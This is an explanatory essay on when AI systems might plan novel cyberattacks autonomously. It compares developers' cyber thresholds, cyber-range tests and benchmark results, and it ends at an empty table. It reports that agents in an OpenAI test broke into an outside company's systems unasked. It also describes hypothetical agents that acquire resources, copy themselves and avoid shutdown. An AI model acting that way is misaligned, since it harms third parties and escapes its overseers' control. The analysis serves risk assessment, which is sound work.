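# When AI systems will devise new and more sophisticated cyberattack strategies on their own

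## What the expected shift is

The expected shift is from people planning cyberattacks to AI systems planning them. In the older arrangement, a person decides what to attack, in what order and by what means, and an AI system saves labour by carrying out the plan. In the newer arrangement, the person only states a goal, and the system has to examine the target, choose an approach, try it, and change course when something fails.

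OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, and its highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach that level in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. The second describes the expected shift almost exactly. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached Critical. Either condition is enough, though, and the capability results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) all concern finding flaws and building ways to exploit them, so the announcement leaves open how original the model's plans are.

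As of December 2026, AI models have shown in tests much of the ability to devise new cyberattack strategies on their own. Without human help, two OpenAI models broke through the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). However, their safeguards were off and, as *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes, no security team was watching. Most recorded attacks still use familiar methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn but nothing new in the weaknesses behind them, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

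### What a cyberattack consists of

A cyberattack is an attempt to read, change or disrupt a computer system against its owner's wishes. In most attacks, the attacker finds a way in, then gains wider access, because the first machine or account they reach is rarely the one they need. Then they do what they came for, such as copying documents, altering a payment or stopping a service.

NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper for ordinary organisations, divides the sequence a little differently, into survey, delivery, breach and affect. Survey is the study of the target, and delivery means getting into a position to use a weakness. Breach is the unauthorised entry itself, and affect covers everything afterwards, including the spread to other machines. The stages often repeat, since a persistent attacker probes, learns something and goes back. This takes planning, because a fixed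 set of steps works only while the target matches it, and somebody has to decide what to do when it doesn't.

An attack strategy is the plan that links the attacker's goal to a sequence of steps, and a technique is the method for a single step. A new strategy can consist entirely of old techniques. According to the NCSC white paper, however inventive the technique, the attacker succeeds because of an unfixed flaw, a misused feature or somebody's mistake. So the agency's finding that this autumn's attacks exploited old weaknesses does not by itself show whether the strategies were old.

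A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to break security. Official definitions are often wider. The NCSC also counts user error and features that attackers can misuse, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes weak procedures and internal controls. An *exploit* is something, often a short program, that makes practical use of a vulnerability. People may know about a flaw for a long time before anyone produces an exploit for it, and for many flaws nobody ever does.

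A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to prepare. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers vulnerabilities in hardware and firmware, the low-level code built into devices, as well as in software. In 2016 the NCSC put the market price of a zero-day at hundreds of thousands of pounds. The agency also noted that this advantage wears off quickly, because once others discover a purpose-built attack, it usually becomes a ready-made tool, sometimes within days.

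Attackers of all skill levels tend to try ready-made tools first, and those tools work because so many organisations neglect basic security. An attacker whose old methods still work has little reason to invent new ones, so when attacks that use AI are unoriginal, that partly reflects how weak the targets were.

### Agents, hardened targets and cyber ranges

A language model on its own only produces text. An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from the New Zealand government's cyber agency, NCSC, describes agentic models as ones that can perceive, reason, plan and act independently towards specific goals. Planning is useful here only with the loop. Without it, a model can write a plausible plan for attacking a network it has never seen, but it has no way to learn that the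 plan is wrong.

A *hardened target* is a system that its owners configure and maintain to resist skilled attackers. If the target is also defended, people or monitoring software watch for intruders and respond. AISI made this distinction in April 2026, after testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. AISI reported that the model could exploit systems with weak security, and that the institute's next tests would need networks that were both hardened and defended, with active monitoring and real-time response. OpenAI's Critical threshold mentions only hardened targets, so a model could in principle meet it even if all its attacks were detected.

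Testers cannot responsibly let a model attack a real company, so they use a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for safely testing attack or defence skills. In July 2026 AISI described its ranges as networks that experts build from machines, services and vulnerabilities, arranged so that one step leads to the next. The attacker started with initial access already in place. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for triggering alerts. Completing such a range is good evidence that a model can widen its access and reach an objective over many steps. It is weaker evidence that the model can break in or stay unnoticed, and weaker still that it can invent new strategies, because the range's builders had already planned a route for it to find.

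### Four levels of AI involvement

There are many intermediate cases between a person using AI as a tool and a person only stating a goal. The working division below is not an industry standard.

| Level | Who makes the plan | Who carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI advises | A person | A person |
| 2. AI performs single tasks | A person | The AI does the pieces it receives, a person does the rest |
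| 3. AI runs most of an operation under human direction | A person sets the outline and takes the main decisions, the AI fills in details | Mostly the AI |
| 4. AI plans and runs the whole | The AI, from a goal | The AI |

To illustrate the differences outside computing, suppose a woman wants to gather her family for her grandmother's ninetieth birthday. If the AI only advises, she asks it how people organise reunions, then does everything herself. If it performs single tasks, she has already chosen the date and hotel, and the AI drafts the invitation or compares room prices and gives her the result.

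When the AI runs most of the operation, the organiser still sets the date, town and budget. The AI sends the invitations, follows up with cousins who haven't replied, books the rooms, and checks with her if the hotel cancels. At the highest level, she gives it only a goal, which is to get as many relatives as possible in one room before the birthday for under £3,000. The AI finds that most of the family live abroad and that eleven of them already have tickets to a wedding in Lisbon in May, so it books a restaurant there for the day after the wedding. Checking calendars and booking tables are routine tasks, but the AI came up with the idea of meeting in Lisbon on its own.

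The hardest distinction to draw is between an operation that a person directs and one that the AI plans itself. A person might approve every step of a plan that the AI wrote, or might write detailed instructions and leave the AI to carry them out alone. *Autonomy* means how much of the choosing and doing a system handles without a person directing each step. A system can have much more autonomy in doing than in choosing. For example, a program that works unattended for a week through a list somebody else wrote carries out the tasks by itself but chooses hardly any of them.

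The security company Irregular draws a similar line in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on well-scoped single tasks and on whole operations that require planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once. Its average success rate on the whole operations was 59%, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The single-task and whole-operation scores are not directly comparable, since solving a task once in several tries is easier than solving it reliably, but the model still failed a large share of the work that requires planning.

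Real attacks do not always stay at one level. In the incidents behind the NCSC's autumn warning, AI agents searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Agents then used some of the footholds they had gained for further activity, and human intruders used others, according to the agency's post, quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has also seen attackers use an AI framework that autonomously turned flaws into working attacks. The framework had a high degree of autonomy in that part of the attack, but this does not necessarily mean that the AI chose the strategy.

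AI also doesn't have to reach the highest level to do damage. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, separates four dimensions in which AI can outdo human attackers: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. They argue that excelling in one is enough to be useful, though they expect AI to excel in all four eventually. The shift to AI-made strategies belongs mainly under sophistication. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but probably not to change their goals much.

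An AI system may also carry out an attack that the person setting its goal did not want. In 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test for OpenAI broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. OpenAI now treats a model's own unauthorised actions as a separate route to serious harm, alongside misuse by criminals.

### Why the timing matters

Organisations need time to install updates, replace old equipment and train staff, and they have long counted on some delay between the discovery of a flaw and its use against them. Schneier, Adkins and Evron think they can no longer count on that delay. The workload is also growing. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK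 faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. One of Horne's colleagues argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the leading models, whose developers control access. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put this gap at four to seven months for cyber abilities, down from six to ten. If this gap holds, defenders have roughly that long between the first sign of a new ability in a leading model and its becoming available to anyone. AISI's comparison covered progress up to February 2026, and it did not claim that open-weight models would match the larger jumps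 that came afterwards.

AI developers need to build safeguards before releasing a model that requires them. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before it had a model near Critical, the framework's top level, but the warning still came suddenly. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It confirmed the designation 25 days later, having held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections.

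The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Official warnings only partly help in estimating when AI systems will devise their own attack strategies. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence in months, not years. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) gives a timeframe of two years for AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure. Both predictions could come true through faster use of old methods, without any AI system devising its own strategy.

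## What counts as independently devising a new strategy

Checking a forecast about AI-devised attack strategies requires defining what counts as such a strategy. Forecasts often confuse autonomy with novelty and sophistication. *Novelty* is how far a plan departs from what people already knew. *Sophistication* is how much skill, coordination and concealment an attack takes, whoever plans it. Each of the three can occur without the other two.

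Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to make money and leaves it running unsupervised over a long weekend. The agent tries to exploit old, well-publicised flaws in the systems of every small business it can reach, then demands a ransom from the four that never installed their updates. It has a lot of autonomy, but criminals have used the same plan for years, and a beginner could have carried it out.

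Novelty can also occur alone. Suppose a museum employee asks a chatbot how to get free tickets, and it suggests a trick that depends on how that museum refunds school groups. As far as anyone can tell, the trick is new, but it takes no skill and the employee does everything by hand.

An attack can be sophisticated without being new or devised by AI. Suppose an intelligence service repeats an operation it ran against another ministry five years ago. The operation requires a dozen specialists and months of careful concealment. AI translates the stolen documents, but people make every decision.

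*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the discovery of zero-days as a jump from exploiting known weaknesses to "independently finding entirely new attack vectors". This wording combines autonomy with a strong form of novelty, but many zero-days are ordinary programming mistakes in places where nobody had looked. The Forum also treats full automation as the point where AI becomes an operator that plans, executes and adapts attacks without guidance, but a fully automated attack can still follow somebody else's plan.

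To count as independently devising a new strategy, an AI system must choose the plan itself, and the plan must be at least partly new. Sophistication matters mainly because simple attacks tend to fail against hardened targets.

### Degrees of novelty

Two people can agree about what an AI system did but disagree about whether it devised anything new, because they require different degrees of novelty.

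The lowest degree of novelty is a new flaw of a known kind. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra found a memory-corruption flaw in a widely used database system. The flaw was new, but programmers have made mistakes of that type for decades. Finding it counts as a success for a forecast that AI would find zero-days, but not for a forecast that AI would devise new strategies, because an attacker still needs a plan for using the flaw.

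A new combination of known techniques is closer to a strategy, but new combinations are easy to make. An attacker who knows twenty techniques and uses five of them, each once, can produce 1,860,480 different sequences, so almost any long attack is the first of its exact kind. A forecaster should therefore count a combination as a new strategy only if it achieves something that the techniques don't achieve in their usual arrangements, or gets past defenders who were ready for each technique separately.

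An attacker can also adapt a plan to an unfamiliar target. For example, a regional water company might use a billing system built by an engineer who has since retired and left no manual. No playbook covers that system, so an intruder has to work out what it does, who relies on it and which familiar approach makes sense there. Skilled human attackers do this routinely, and it is a large part of planning in practice. Adapting a plan this way should be enough for a forecaster who wants to know when AI can replace the human planner, but not for one who expects AI to surprise experienced defenders, who might recognise every move.

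The most demanding degree is a kind of attack that nobody had described before. The Morris worm of 1988 comes close. It spread by itself to roughly a tenth of the computers then on the internet and was the first worm to cause widespread disruption, although the idea of a self-spreading program was older. Any forecaster would accept a comparable invention by an AI as a new strategy, but requiring one would hold AI to a standard that very few human attackers have ever met.

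The most sensible test for questions of timing is where the plan came from. A plan is a *novel strategy* if no person supplied it and the system did not copy it from a known playbook. This includes entirely new kinds of attack, combinations of techniques that accomplish something new, and real adaptation to an unfamiliar target. Finding a flaw does not by itself count as a novel strategy.

### The two conditions of OpenAI's Critical threshold

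OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also separates its two cybersecurity levels largely by novelty. A model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" reaches only the lower level, High. The higher level, Critical, is for capabilities that could create a new type of threat "with no ready precedent", and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions.

One condition, which could be called the exploit condition, requires a model with tools to be able to find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits without human help. The exploits must cover every level of severity and work against many well-protected critical systems in real use. The other, the strategy condition, requires the model to carry out its own "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given "only a high level desired goal".

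The exploit condition mostly requires breadth, since one brilliant break-in would not cover many systems or all severity levels. The strategy condition sets no minimum number of successes, so a few might be enough. However, it covers everything from the goal to the result, and the plan must be new.

Showing that a model meets the exploit condition does not show that it meets the strategy condition. Similarly, a locksmith who can open any lock has not shown that he can plan a burglary, which also requires choosing a house, knowing when the owners are away, recognising what is worth taking and getting out unseen. A model could in principle meet the strategy condition without finding a single zero-day, because attackers can also use people's mistakes and features that work as designed.

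OpenAI's tests of Astra, the model it rated Critical, illustrate the difference. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts set the model to work on a browser and the core of an operating system. They could supervise it only for safety and to validate results, and could not offer ideas or influence its direction. This is good evidence of autonomy, because in most such AI-assisted research a person points the model at promising areas and steers it away from dead ends. But the experts chose the targets and the objective, so Astra never had to decide what to attack or how a break-in would serve a larger purpose.

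The model did have to plan in Irregular's tests of whole operations, but the scores measure only whether it completed the operation, not whether its plan was original.

The exploit results arguably already count as strategy. OpenAI reported that Astra combined several flaws into chains, and choosing which flaws to combine is planning on a small scale. The framework also lists operations that involve new zero-days as an example of novel operations, alongside new methods of command and control (how an intruder directs the machines they have taken over). On this generous reading, almost any complete attack that uses a new zero-day is novel. On a stricter reading, the plan must be new as well as its parts, and OpenAI has not published evidence that Astra's plans were new. The stricter reading fits the word "strategies" better and keeps the two conditions distinct.

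"Hardened" is nearly as ambiguous. OpenAI described its browser and operating system targets as hardened, while Irregular saw no successful attacks by the same model on *fully* hardened targets, and both can be right. OpenAI's experts found that the first browser build Astra broke into lacked some of the public release's protections, and the model succeeded against the release itself only after further work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry has limited consensus on best practice in security, so two testers can apply the same threshold to targets of quite different difficulty.

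The wording may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would develop the framework further to reflect what future models can do. A forecast that a model will "reach Critical" should therefore specify the version of the framework, and preferably the condition too.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

A definition from March 2026 instead emphasizes how long a system can operate on its own. It describes a *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent*, or HACCA, as an AI system that can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks to months without continuous human oversight. A HACCA needs the operational capabilities to keep itself running, which are setting up its own computing infrastructure, obtaining money and computing power, coordinating copies of itself and avoiding shutdown.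 It also needs the offensive capabilities to run multi-stage attacks, avoid detection and keep access to the networks it has entered.

A HACCA has to reach at least the middle level of a five-level scale for cyber operations devised by the research organisation RAND. That level is equivalent to ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. Criminal groups at that level have carried out attacks as disruptive as the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator. The scale runs from an amateur with up to $1,000 and several days to a leading state that commits up to 1,000 people and $1 billion to a single operation.

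This definition is demanding, but it doesn't require novelty. A system that used the same advanced methods as today's best criminal groups would qualify if it could keep going alone and adjust when defenders responded. Its autonomy is measured by how long its tasks would take a human expert. Task length indicates how much work a system can do by itself, but it is a poor measure of how much the system decides for itself, since a long task can come with detailed instructions.

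A system could also meet OpenAI's strategy condition and fall well short of being a HACCA. Suppose an agent receives only a goal, invents an original plan and carries it out against a hardened target in one afternoon, on computers that its owner rents. It has devised a new strategy without showing that it can support itself or sustain a campaign. A forecast of when HACCAs will arrive could therefore give a date that is later than the first AI-devised strategy but earlier than the first attack of a kind that nobody has seen.

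OpenAI also separates cyber skill from *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Its framework lists long-range autonomy as a research category. Research categories are capabilities that don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for close tracking, in some cases because nobody can measure them rigorously enough.

### Thresholds at other developers

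The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' cyber thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas. One is *uplift*, the extra ability that a person with limited expertise gains from the model. The other is an attack that the AI carries out from beginning to end without human intervention. Neither idea requires the AI to devise a new strategy.

Meta's thresholds resemble OpenAI's two conditions but omit the word "novel". One covers automatically compromising a company-sized network that follows best practice, and another covers automatically finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. Amazon's threshold covers models that would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation.

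A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold, as the Forum quoted it in February 2026, if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could do this by making old attacks much easier for many people. This focus on harm fits version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which lists the cyber levels under misuse, separately from the levels for misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend). In an April 2026 addition to its post about the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a further tier, called tracked capability levels, in certain domains.

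Anthropic currently has no direct equivalent. The Forum quoted an earlier Anthropic policy that covered the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, for example by discovering new zero-day exploit chains. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a table of four thresholds, none of which is specifically about cyber operations. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research.

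The definitions differ most in what has to be new:

| Definition | Must the AI act without people? | What must be new? | What must the target be like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, exploit condition | Yes | The flaws | Many hardened critical systems |
| OpenAI, strategy condition | Yes, from a goal alone | The strategy | Hardened |
| HACCA | Yes, for weeks to months | Nothing | Well-defended networks |
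| Meta, network threshold | Yes | Nothing | A company-sized network that follows best practice |
| Meta, zero-day threshold | Yes | The flaws | Popular software with good security |
| Amazon | No, it helps a moderately skilled person | The flaws | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, February 2026 | No | Nothing | Not specified |
| Anthropic, earlier policy | No, enhancing attacks is enough | Nothing, though new exploit chains are an example | Not specified |

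Only OpenAI's strategy condition requires the plan itself to be new. A developer can therefore correctly announce that a model has crossed its cyber threshold without having tested for the shift that forecasters have in mind.

Anthropic's treatment of biological and chemical weapons suggests a more practical way to define novelty. Anthropic separates novel weapons from known ones. For novel weapons, it asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, instead of having to recruit one. In a cyber version, testers would ask whether a model could replace one of the few people who can plan original operations. They could compare the model with those people directly, which is easier than proving that nobody has ever thought of a particular plan.

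### New compared with what?

A plan is only new relative to some body of knowledge. It might be missing from the model's training data but familiar to professional intruders. Or it might seem new to the testers but come from an old conference talk in the training data. Even a plan that appears nowhere in public may already be known to an intelligence service, because these services don't publish their best work.

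OpenAI ran into this problem when it tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thought exposure to those flaws in training might have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. The switch showed flexibility, but it depended on Astra remembering the second flaw. Someone who saw only Astra's actions could have mistaken the switch for an inventive change of plan.

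OpenAI then built a version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI reported that Astra still did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra can't have memorised unpublished flaws, so this is strong evidence of novelty, though only in the flaws.

Testers can't easily do the same for strategies, because a strategy has no disclosure date. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, helps an analyst check whether a single technique is familiar, but it is much less useful for judging a plan that combines dozens of techniques against one target. A knowledge cutoff is also a weaker guarantee when the model can search the web during the test.

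Private material partly solves the problem. SRE-Bench, a test of working out what software does without its source code, uses 19 privately developed programs, so the answers should not be in any model's training data. OpenAI reports that Astra fully solved 99.2% of the challenges within four tries. This is evidence that Astra can understand unfamiliar software, which is one part of adapting a plan to an unfamiliar target, but the test does not require an attack plan.

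Scoring rules can also hide originality. In ExploitGym, another test in the system card, a success counts only if the model used the flaw that the testers intended. This rule prevents models from scoring through unrelated shortcuts, but it also counts an ingenious alternative route as a failure. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives models more freedom. Testers set an objective on real software or hardware without planting a flaw or fixing a route, though someone must still establish afterwards whether the model's route was new.

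A successful attack strategy also stops being new as others copy it and defenders learn to expect it. Developers handle a similar problem by fixing a baseline date. When deciding which risks to track, OpenAI considers whether people could already cause the same harm with tools available in, for example, 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with the best AI models of 2023. For an attack strategy, experts could use a full record of what the model did to search for precedents up to a stated date. Ideally, they would also search its training data, which outsiders generally can't do. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra include no such search.

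## Extracting knowledge and condensing it

An attacker must learn about an unfamiliar system before planning an attack. Sources include program code, documents and the system's responses, but most of what they contain is irrelevant. *Extraction* means finding the facts that matter. *Condensation* means reducing them to a description of the system that is short enough to plan with but contains everything the plan depends on.

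Suppose a property manager takes over an old block of flats, along with forty boxes of letters, invoices and certificates. She extracts knowledge when she notices in a plumber's letter from 2019 that one valve controls the heating on both staircases. She condenses it when she writes one page of notes to use when something breaks in January, and has to decide whether to include the valve. If she leaves it out, having once read the letter won't help her much.

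A planner also needs *refinement*, the ability to improve the plan after a step fails. These three names are only a convenient way to organize the published bottlenecks. Researchers usually report results by task, and most tasks need more than one of these abilities, so a failure rarely shows which one was missing.

### The 2024 study of known flaws

An early experiment comes close to measuring extraction alone. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 *one-day* vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some system owners have not yet fixed. They rebuilt the flawed software in an isolated environment and gave AI agents general tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The agents could also read each flaw's entry in a public catalogue. These entries describe the flaw but often don't explain how to exploit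 it.

With the entry, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five tries, while nine other models exploited none. Without it, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%).

For the most part, GPT-4 could exploit a flaw but couldn't find one. However, without the description, it still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases, and it exploited only one of those five. The description must therefore have done more than reveal the flaw. It may also have helped the agent choose which of its many candidate flaws to focus on.

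The agent also didn't search longer when it had more to find. Its runs averaged about 21 actions without the description and 24 with it. Fang and colleagues suspect this was partly because GPT-4 could handle only a limited amount of text at once, which would make it partly a failure to condense information. In an average run, the model read 347,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and wrote 1,700, because many of the tools returned whole web pages or logs. One successful run took 100 actions, 70 of which only navigated the website.

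The study tested only 15 flaws, so the 7% success rate reflects a single success, and one more would have doubled it. The researchers used only flaws they could reproduce, which ruled out closed-source software. The 87% rate counts a flaw as exploited if any of five tries worked, while single tries succeeded 40% of the time. Memorization probably explains little of the result, since GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended.

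In his Cambridge master's thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) criticised research on agents that carry out cyberattacks more broadly, because a lack of common standards and published code makes the results hard to compare. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt from the public version for ethical reasons and offered it on request. This was responsible, but it makes it harder for others to judge how much of the success came from the prompt.

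### Finding unknown flaws unaided

GPT-4 is long obsolete, and later systems find flaws without being given a description of them. From 2023 to 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, describes a final in which seven of the original 42 teams let their systems run for about 143 hours with no human intervention. The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of these by hand, drawing on old flaws, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

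Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws. After the contest, DARPA paid the finalists to continue working on other important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

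The contest was easier in some ways than the task GPT-4 failed. Each scored program came with ready-made entry points for automated testing. For 30 of the 63 flaws, the systems had to search only a recent change to the program. These changes were at most about 1,400 lines long, while the largest whole program had 4.9 million lines. To prove a flaw, a system only had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing, which is far less than a working attack requires.

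The systems also relied on more than language models. Five of the seven teams combined the models with *fuzzing*, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to see what breaks. The other two used fuzzing to find the flaws and language models only in a supporting role. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most advanced reasoning models. Its engineers had divided the problem into small, well-defined parts beforehand, and they used language models only where conventional tools fell short. The systems ran without people during the final, but people had already decided much of how they would search. Theori, which came third, left far more of those decisions to its agents, so both approaches were still competitive in 2025.

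Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview needed much less direction. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human steering. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

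One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, for 27 years. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that much other software uses to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The tools evidently reached the line easily, but finding the flaw required working out how the line would behave in a situation that the tests had never produced. Language models add this kind of reasoning about code to older tools.

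A later update from Anthropic gives some idea of the model's accuracy. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The model was better at spotting flaws than at judging their severity. A planner needs both skills, since a long list of real flaws can be useless if they are all trivial.

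Most of the findings have had no such check. Five months into the project, only 9.8% had reached the people who maintain the software, according to the security company VulnCheck, because people still have to validate each finding and coordinate the repair. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier accepts that the model is finding many flaws but denies that it does so better than other models. He also calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

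Some evidence supports Schneier's comparison. On a set of expert-level tasks from AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Those tasks cover more than finding flaws, so the scores don't settle which model is better at it. Even if Mythos Preview was ahead, independent testers have also seen another company's model find unknown flaws.

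OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved 86 of the 226 objectives in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some objectives required finding a new flaw, and others required using a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top tier, Elite. The best models now routinely discover flaws without help, but they are still far from breaking into every target they are given.

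### Context limits and memory

Most of these discoveries came from studying software, which stays the same while the model works. But an intruder can learn about a network only gradually, by acting in it. A detail found in the first hour may not become useful until the tenth, when an AI agent may no longer have it.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the smallest window in the tests was 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words. An agent can fill even a window of that size, because its history includes every command it has issued and all the output it received, and logs and web pages are long.

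One solution is *compaction*. When the context window is filling up, the model writes a summary that replaces the older text. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, set this to happen at 130,000 tokens. Another solution is for the agent to save notes in files and reopen them later. Notes can preserve exact wording, but they help only if the agent opens the right file at the right time. A summary is always in view, but if it leaves something out, the agent may have to find it again, and it may not notice that anything is missing.

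For a long time, giving agents a larger *token budget*, the total amount a model may read and write during an attempt, made little difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that many models soon stopped improving because they struggled to track the state of a task, recover from failures and plan far ahead. The larger budget mostly raised the cost of failed attempts. An agent that loses track of what it has tried can easily spend the extra tokens repeating it.

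Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a similar weakness. Models commonly did well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put those tasks in order, follow an operation with several branches or fix their own errors.

This began to change in November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that models released from then on could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cyber tests usually allowed. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so adding 25 million tokens to a budget of 25 million helped about as much as adding one million to a budget of one million. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit still cost only around $10 on average.

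These token budgets overstate how much new information an agent handles, since it normally rereads much of its history at every step. They still matter a great deal for measuring what models can do. AISI allows just 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates how fast cyber ability is doubling, so that it can compare older and newer models, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the newer ones can do.

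McFadyen and colleagues examined results from ten models on 71 short cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at the limit. On one software engineering test, however, raising the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. On the cyber tasks, newer models solved problems that older ones could not, succeeded more consistently and needed fewer tokens for the problems they solved. Larger budgets therefore explain only part of the progress, since models also use them better. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them, including the compaction tool.

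### "The Last Ones"

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" tests whether a model can stay coherent over a long task. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The standard budget is 100 million tokens per attempt. Models get feedback only on whether they have completed the whole attack, so they have to track their own progress.

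AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the same model and for GPT-5.5. In AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, that model had finished only twice. In July, AISI and the US government's centre for testing AI, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2026).

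| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
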